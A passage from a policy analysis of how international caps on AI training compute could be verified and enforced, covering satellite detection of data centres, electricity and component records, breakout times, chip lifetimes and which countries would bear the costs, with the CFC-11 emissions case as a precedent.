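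Emissions then fell by an estimated 18,000 tonnes in a year, give or take 6,000, to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, according to *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021). The researchers combined NOAA's data with readings from the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), a separate network that analyses air at five remote stations. By early 2020, both networks were recording the fastest decline in concentration since regular measurements began in the 1970s.

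Park, Western and colleagues (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, used the Gosan and Hateruma stations again and estimated that eastern China emitted 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 2019, give or take 1,000, about 10,000 less than in 2014–2017. They also tracked carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Its emissions were higher than expected after 2013 and fell a year or two before those of CFC-11, as they would if factories stopped making CFC-11 before foam makers used up their supplies. This supports the case for illegal production, since leaking foam wouldn't release carbon tetrachloride.

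### What the stations missed

Nobody has found the source of the rest of the increase. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the global fall in emissions, with an uncertainty of 30 percentage points, so other regions probably contributed too. But large parts of the world are too far from any station for scientists to estimate their emissions separately.

The stations also couldn't measure production directly, because most of the CFC-11 in new insulating foam stays there for years. The 2021 paper by Montzka and colleagues estimates that unreported production was between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018 and added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the banks. The highest estimate for the banks is about eight times the lowest, so these measurements could show that somebody had broken the production limit but not by how much.

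Inspections didn't settle the question, because Chinese inspectors found only a small amount of production compared with what the air measurements implied.

The process was also slow. Emissions began to rise around 2013, but the first paper came out in May 2018. Montzka's team had presented the slowdown at conferences in 2016, but was still asking whether changes in the atmosphere could explain it.

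According to The Conversation (2019), the episode exposed gaps in the networks for measuring regional emissions. In response, the treaty's parties took steps to expand measurements in key regions so they could locate unexpected emissions sooner.

Scientists have since used the same approach for other chemicals. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* analysed about 12,000 air samples from two sites there and found that the region still emitted about 7,600 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride a year. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* used similar measurements for HFC-23, the by-product whose emissions governments now have to calculate at each factory. It found that eastern China's emissions fell from 8,000 tonnes in 2018 to 5,600 in 2023.

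Emissions like these can occur without anyone breaking the treaty, because it still allows factories to use some banned chemicals as feedstock. Bourguet and Lickley (2024), in *Bayesian modeling of HFC production pipeline suggests growth in unreported CFC by-product*, attribute about 90% of CFC-113 emissions to the chemical's use as feedstock for a common refrigerant. To tell permitted leaks from illegal production, someone still has to inspect factories and their records.

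### Why AI chips are harder to measure

CFC-11 is unusually easy to check from a distance. It has no significant natural source, it mixes throughout the atmosphere, and scientists can measure it without permission from the country that emits it. NOAA's estimates of its average concentration are accurate to about 0.1%.

AI chips release nothing that can be measured in the atmosphere as CFC-11 can. They draw electricity and give off heat, but so do other industrial sites, such as aluminium smelters. Estimates of chip sales are so rough that an increase of 25%, like the one in CFC-11 emissions, could easily go unnoticed. Inspectors would have to combine weaker kinds of evidence, such as satellite images, electricity records, company accounts and the output of component makers.

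### Searching for data centres with satellites

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outside. Analysts can identify cooling towers and chillers in satellite images, estimate their cooling capacity, and use that to estimate the site's power and number of chips.

In *Google Omaha*, Epoch AI uses images, regulatory filings and the chips available to Google to estimate that the Nebraska site has 237 megawatts (MW) of power for computing and about 199,000 H100-equivalents. It projects that the site will have 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028.

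As Google installed more efficient chips, the site's computing capacity would rise from about 840 to 2,300 H100-equivalents per megawatt. With the 2028 mix of chips, the current 237 MW could power around 540,000 H100-equivalents. Analysts who knew the site's power use but not its mix of chips could misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of almost three.

Satellites work best when analysts already know where to look. To find a secret site, analysts need a feature that distinguishes it from ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. A 10 MW site would fit in a building of around 2,000 square metres but would need large cooling towers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43%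 of larger ones. A row of towers beside a small building would therefore stand out.

A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents could use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One with 100 would fit in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units.

The table combines these sizes with the computation each site could perform if its chips ran at 40% of peak speed:

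| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large cooling system | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers | 3 days | 1 month | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Ordinary chillers | 1 month | 10 months | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A container with air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years | 800 years |

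Satellites could help enforce Aguirre's limit of 10^27 FLOP, because a site too small to detect would take years to reach it. They would help much less with the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which a site with 1,000 chips could reach in a month.

The detection limit also depends on power rather than computing speed. If a 10 MW site had as many chips per megawatt as Epoch AI projects for Omaha in 2028, it would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. As chips become more efficient, more computing power will fit into sites that are hard to detect.

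### How good is the evidence for 10 megawatts?

The 10 MW figure comes mainly from a single test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a classifier that identifies data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW).

Four sites are too few to establish a threshold. The sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true threshold could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites were in the sample, so the classifier's perfect score on them is hard to interpret. If there were 20, the classifier would have had about a 5% chance of finding them all even if it normally missed one in seven.

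They also don't report how often the classifier mistakes other buildings for data centres. That error rate matters a great deal in a nationwide search. If inspectors searched 1 million buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them, they would have to check 10,000 false leads to find perhaps a handful of hidden sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on one analysis. They think intelligence agencies might be able to find smaller sites, but that governments could hide larger ones. They say nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they expect the largest to be hard to hide.

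Researchers using public sources have mostly looked for much larger sites. Epoch AI warns that many data centres below 100 MW could together hold significant computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. It adds that even a perfect analysis of a data centre might not show who is using it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, partly because developers can train one model across many small sites. Satellite searches would then be most useful for finding chips made before tracking began.

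### Electricity records

A data centre usually draws about the same amount of power day and night, while an office building uses much less at night. Inspectors could look for this pattern in electricity companies' records, but many other customers also have steady demand. Steel mills, paper mills and chemical plants can have similar loads, and the United States alone has at least 137 sites for mining cryptocurrency. An estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which is probably an underestimate.

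A hidden data centre drawing 0.1 MW would be one of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government breaking the treaty could prevent. An operator could avoid the company's records altogether by generating its own power.

Electricity records are more useful when combined with satellite images. If satellites miss 30% of hidden sites and electricity records miss 50%, using both should miss 15%, as long as the two methods fail for unrelated reasons. But an underground site with its own generators could go undetected by both. Sensors that detect vibrations from cooling equipment might help confirm a suspected site, but they have to be close to it, so inspectors couldn't use them to search a whole country.

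Intercepting internet traffic is unlikely to help much, because the chips in a training run exchange data mostly on the data centre's internal network.

### Company accounts

Listed companies have to report sales, spending and inventory to their investors whether or not a treaty exists. These reports sometimes reveal chips that sales figures leave out. After the United States restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20 inventory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* divides that amount by the estimated cost of making each chip and gets 600,000 to 700,000 unsold H20s. Other analysts had independently reached the same range.

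Such comparisons work best for a large event that affects one product, because companies normally combine many products in their published figures, as Nvidia does with its inventory. Huawei publishes much less about its chips than Nvidia does. A government that wanted to hide a programme could also pay for it secretly or use a company that doesn't publish accounts.

### Comparing components with finished chips

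The output of memory and packaging suppliers offers a more direct check on chip production. Inspectors could calculate

**unexplained components = output − components in declared chips − stocks − scrap**

A large remainder would suggest that somebody had made undeclared chips. Epoch AI's estimates of HBM use by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon already make a rough version of this calculation possible.

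In the last quarter of 2024, about $2.65 billion of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), or 36% of the supply, was unexplained. Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before the American restrictions, and Samsung's December deliveries to them were worth an estimated $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion, roughly half to two-thirds of the unexplained amount. In the following quarter, after the restrictions began, the unexplained amount fell to about $940 million, or 15% of the supply.

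This is the closest AI equivalent to the CFC-11 discovery, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The four companies used between 64% and 68% of the world's HBM throughout 2024, so around a third was unexplained all year. Only its dollar value changed, rising by roughly $1 billion in one quarter as the whole market grew. Analysts also already knew about the stockpiling from other reports, without which they could easily have attributed the remainder to other chip designers, unused stock or errors in the estimates.

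Annual totals are more reliable than quarterly ones because they depend less on when a company used each part. Epoch AI calculates only about a 5% chance that the four companies' estimated use of HBM in 2025 exceeded the total supply, so they probably did not use all of it. But a remainder of 10% in a $35 billion market is $3.5 billion of memory, enough for about 1.2 million B200s at $15 per gigabyte.

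Wafer estimates have similar errors. SemiAnalysis put TSMC's 2025 shipments of 3 nm wafers at about 1,185,000, and Epoch AI's central estimate was about 1,278,000. The two differ by only 8%, but the difference of 93,000 wafers would be enough for 1.4 million large AI chips, at 15 chips per wafer.

Inspectors with access to factory records could do much better. In the earlier example, they used wafer and packaging records to identify 190,000 B200s that a factory might not have declared. Comparing records is most convincing when they come from different countries. A company that wanted to hide chips made with South Korean memory and Taiwanese packaging would need false records in both places. If China made the memory, the processors and the finished chips, one government could influence all the records.

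### Could a model's abilities reveal hidden compute?

A powerful model might be evidence of a violation. Models trained with more compute are usually more capable, so inspectors could test a new model, estimate how much compute it needed and compare the estimate with what the developer declared.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025. Two years later, another developer releases an equally capable model and says it used only 10^24 FLOP. Whether inspectors should believe this depends on how quickly algorithms have improved:

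| Yearly reduction in the compute needed | Compute needed in 2027 | Would 10^24 FLOP be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | No |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | Almost |
| Fourfold | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | Yes |

The same model could be evidence of cheating or of a good research team. Uncertainty about CFC-11's lifetime was less of a problem because it largely cancelled out when scientists compared one period with another, but the rate at which algorithms improve can change from year to year and differ between developers.

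A developer could also train a model on another model's answers, steal someone else's model, or give its model more time to work on each question. Any of these could make a model perform better than its declared training compute would suggest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that the science of testing models is still at an early stage and that inspectors would need to make sure they were testing the right model.

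A developer could also hide a violation by keeping its model secret. Foam makers couldn't stop some of their CFC-11 from escaping into the air, but a model can stay inside a data centre indefinitely. If a developer released a model that was much better than expected, inspectors would have a reason to examine its chips and training records. They would learn little from weak releases, because the developer could be using a stronger model in private.

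## How fast would each cap work, and how fast could a party undo it?

Discovering a violation helps only if other governments still have time to respond. That depends partly on how soon a cap takes effect and on breakout time, the time a party that abandons the treaty needs to do what the treaty prevented.

### Delays before each cap takes effect

A cap on compute use could end a large training run on the treaty's first day, because the developer only has to stop the job. Confirming that every developer has stopped would take longer, since most methods for checking workloads aren't ready.

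A stock cap could just as quickly stop known owners from installing more chips, but nobody can tell whether a country is within its limit until it has declared its chips. The MIRI draft allows 120 days for this. Scher and colleagues think governments could locate large data centres within days or weeks. Moving scattered chips into declared sites could take longer, because someone may have to build space for them first.

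Some countries might have to give up chips. Suppose a country has 1 million H100-equivalents and a limit of 700,000. It could switch off and seal the extra 300,000 within days. Destroying them would take 60 days if inspectors could witness the destruction of 5,000 a day. The country could later break the seals and use the chips again, but it would have to replace any chips it had destroyed.

A production cap works most slowly because it leaves existing chips running. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could use about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, enough to perform 10^27 FLOP in 17 days at 40% of peak speed. If all chip production had stopped then, OpenAI could get no more chips from anyone else, and 10% of its chips went out of service each year, it would still have about 1.03 million H100-equivalents after five years and could perform 10^27 FLOP in 28 days. If 20% went out of service each year,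 it would have 570,000 and need 51 days.

### Breakout times

A party that leaves the treaty has to get its chips running and then complete the training run:

**breakout time = time to get chips running + size of the run ÷ FLOP/s the chips achieve**

At 40% of peak speed, 1 million H100-equivalents achieve 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s and perform 10^27 FLOP in about 29 days. A party with 100,000 needs about 290 days. A cluster of 16, the largest that the MIRI draft allows to go undeclared, would take about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP, or two years at the higher speed that Scher and colleagues assume.

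Under a use cap, the chips are already in working data centres. A party without enough chips also needs somewhere to put new ones. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI data in which the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about four months and the fastest planned gigawatt site will take 12. A gigawatt can power roughly 1 million H100s.

Factories take longer. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024, even though it already had the designs, the experience and access to ASML's machines.

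The table estimates how long different parties would need for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

| What the party has when it leaves | What it must do first | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million H100-equivalents in use | Nothing | 29 days |
| 100,000 in use | Nothing | 290 days |
| 1 million in storage | Build a gigawatt data centre | 13 months |
| No AI chips, but factories that can make 1 million a year | Make and install chips | 8 months or more |
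| No AI chips or factories | Build factories, then make and install chips | More than 4 years |

The fourth row allows 16 weeks between making the dies and shipping the first chips, and assumes each chip joins the run as soon as it ships. The last row assumes the party can build as quickly as TSMC did. A country without foreign equipment would need much longer, perhaps the decade or more that Scher and colleagues estimate.

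A cap on installed chips doesn't automatically give more warning than a cap on compute use. A country allowed 1 million installed chips could still finish in 29 days. Finishing would take a full year only if the cap were 80,000 chips or lower. The United States had roughly 14 million at the end of 2025, judging by its 72% share of recent additions, so it would have to give up more than 99% of them to meet that cap.

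A treaty could also require notice before a party withdraws. Finke recommends four months, so that members would be free of the limits before a rival outside the treaty could build a data centre for newly acquired chips. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. It would give other governments about five months' warning, instead of 29 days, before a party with 1 million chips finished its run. But a government that wanted to surprise its rivals wouldn't give notice.

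Governments could use even a short warning if they had prepared. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in known sites partly because other parties could then disable them more easily. A party that expected to lose its data centres within a week would gain little from being able to finish a run in 29 days.

### How continued production shortens the warning

A use cap on its own lets factories keep making chips, so breakout times get shorter. If a country has 1 million chips and its stock grows 2.6-fold a year, in line with recent world growth, a run that takes 29 days now will take 11 days next year and about 4 days the year after.

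*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier AI development while their computing power doubles every six months. One starts six months behind the other. If the trailing country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would reach the leader's frozen level in 12 months. Catching up would take longer than six months because most of its progress at first comes from learning what the leader has done, and it has less to learn as it gets closer. If it waited a year before cheating, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, although the gap between the countries' declared models wouldn't have changed.

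A shorter catch-up time means inspectors must find violations faster, which costs more. In Gan's main example, after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the pause is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it can already catch up in 4.4 months when the pause begins, and the agreement is never worth the cost.

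Gan chose the values of winning, surviving and monitoring for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts. Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is decisive, which it might not be. But the catch-up time falls only because computing power grows during the pause. When Gan makes computing power double every three months, the agreement lasts about 11 months instead of 19, so slower growth should make it last longer. Gan doesn't test a production cap, but the prospect of a longer agreement is a good reason to add one to a use cap, even if the production cap does little in its first year.

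### Are chipmaking machines more dangerous than chips?

The MIRI draft restricts sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips, because Scher and colleagues expect a chip to last only a few years but a factory to keep making new chips for many years.

Some estimates of chip lifetimes support the first part of this argument. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), gives a useful life of one to three years, based partly on a claim by an unnamed Google architect. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that 30% of computing hardware wears out each year. This rate comes from Titan, an American supercomputer whose 18,688 graphics processors lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. But the replacements installed in 2017 lasted significantly longer, which suggests that the original processors were unusually unreliable.

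Records of newer chips suggest longer lives. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that an American research cluster replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year. Those rates are far below 30%, but they come from only six replaced chips, and the H100s had been running for less than five months. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that processors at the French supercomputer Jean Zay do intensive work for five or six years, then lighter work for several more.

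Commercial owners are also keeping old chips. The head of Amazon's cloud business says it has never retired an A100 server, according to ServerNews' *AWS*. CoreWeave has rented out A100s under a contract that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip launched, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. One reason is that owners can't put Nvidia's newest racks in many older halls without rebuilding the power and cooling systems. The new racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling, while those halls can supply only about 20 kilowatts per rack.

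Zeoli notes that cloud companies have retired older models seven to nine years after launch. Individual chips may have been in use for less time, because companies keep buying a model for years after launch. Demand also affects these figures, since even A100 rental prices rose during 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. With those caveats, a service life of six to eight years looks more realistic than three.

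A factory that makes 1 million chips a year for 20 years provides 20 times as much computing as a single sale of 1 million chips, however long the chips last. The totals are 60 million and 3 million chip-years if chips last three years, and 160 million and 8 million if they last eight.

But longer chip lives weaken the case for being relaxed about chip sales. If a country buys 1 million chips and leaves the treaty a year later, it can use them for another seven years instead of two. It can also start a banned run immediately, whereas a factory that has just received its machines may need years to reach full production. A factory also depends on spare parts and materials that other countries could stop supplying, while chips mostly need electricity. Limits on equipment therefore protect best against a slow build-up, but a party planning a quick breakout would want chips.

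### How the caps could work together

A treaty could use records from one stage to check another. Suppose factory records show that a country received 1 million H100-equivalents, but its register of installed chips accounts for only 985,000. Inspectors would then know that 15,000 are missing. At 40% of peak speed, the missing chips could perform at most about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP a year, so they would need more than five years for a run of 10^27 FLOP but less than two days for one of 10^24.

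Inspectors can also use the register to find the other 985,000 chips. If they can check what those chips are doing, hospitals, companies and researchers can keep using them. Without such checks, the parties to the treaty would have to trust the owners or have the chips switched off.

The caps could also take effect in sequence. Developers could stop banned runs on the first day, while inspectors began tracking new chips at the factories and governments prepared their declarations. A production cap would then slow the growth of a cheating party's capabilities. Governments could start these measures before the best workload checks were ready.

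Early tracking keeps the number of hidden chips from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if every new chip goes to a monitored site, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only when a country joins. But errors would carry over from one stage to the next. If a factory failed to report 15,000 chips, they would also be missing from the register, so comparing the two records wouldn't reveal the error.

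### Chips that were never declared

The largest remaining gap is chips made before the treaty that no government declares. Records of new production don't cover them, a stock cap leaves them out, and inspectors can't check what they compute. Koopmanschap and Barten give a rough limit of a million untraced chips. That doesn't mean anyone has a hidden cluster that large, but a tenth as many chips could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP within ten months.

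A hidden stock of chips would eventually shrink as chips wore out, especially if the owner couldn't buy replacements, but better algorithms could more than make up for this. If algorithms improved threefold in a year while 10% of the chips failed, the remaining chips could do the equivalent of 2.7 times as much training as the full stock could the year before.

A developer might prefer newer chips for such a run, but a government breaking a treaty would use whatever it had and might accept a slower run. Epoch AI's "frontier lifespan" measures the time from a chip's release to the last model trained on it that ranked among the world's ten largest, not how long the chip keeps working.

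### Which countries would bear the cost

A cap on the largest training runs would mostly restrict American companies. Chinese developers have less computing power, and some of their leaders have said they may never catch up, according to a former American official interviewed by the Los Angeles Times in May 2026. China says its priority is using AI throughout its economy, which a high limit on training runs would allow. A limit as low as MIRI's would stop Chinese developers too.

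China might still object. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. When the two governments discussed AI risks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation soon turned the conversation to American export controls. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, saw almost no support in Washington for formal talks on governing AI, because policymakers thought the first country to build the most powerful AI would take everything. The two governments have since started a dialogue.

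A stock cap at current levels would preserve American companies' lead but stop them from expanding. After the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had contracts for 4.2 gigawatts of power but only 1.5 gigawatts running, according to Tom's Hardware. A cap imposed then would have left CoreWeave without chips for the other 2.7 gigawatts and unable to meet many of its commitments to customers. China would have fewer planned data centres to cancel, but it would remain far behind and have fewer chips for the factories and services it wants to equip with AI.

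Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the cost of a production cap. TSMC could sell some of its spare wafer capacity to phone makers, but would have more trouble finding other customers for its advanced packaging. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung would have the same trouble with high-bandwidth memory. AI chips accounted for about 90% of that $35 billion market in 2025. If the treaty halved AI chip production and memory prices stayed the same, suppliers would lose about $16 billion in sales a year. Some of that loss would fall on Micron, an American company.

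Scarcity would probably raise prices, which could offset part of the loss. Taiwan also has a security interest in its chip industry, because other countries' dependence on its factories gives them a reason to care what happens to the island. It would want security assurances as well as money.

The Netherlands would lose little from a production cap that covered only AI chips, because ASML's customers would still need machines for phone, computer and memory chips. Limits on the machines themselves would affect ASML's whole business. Under the MIRI draft, China could veto machine sales to TSMC or Samsung, and the United States could veto sales to China. China would probably find the equipment rules hardest to accept, because it wants to increase its advanced chip production several times over.

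The United States and China could start a use cap largely by themselves, since most of the leading developers are based there. A production cap would also need cooperation from Taiwan, South Korea and, if it covered equipment, the Netherlands. None of the three would initially sit on the MIRI draft's Executive Council. They would have good reason to demand a say in setting the cap, or compensation like the payments that helped developing countries comply with the ozone treaty.

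The United States could also offer China more finished chips, installed at monitored sites, if China agreed to limit its new factories. Scher and colleagues' argument about equipment supports this trade. But China would then depend on foreign suppliers, and it is building its own factories largely to avoid that.
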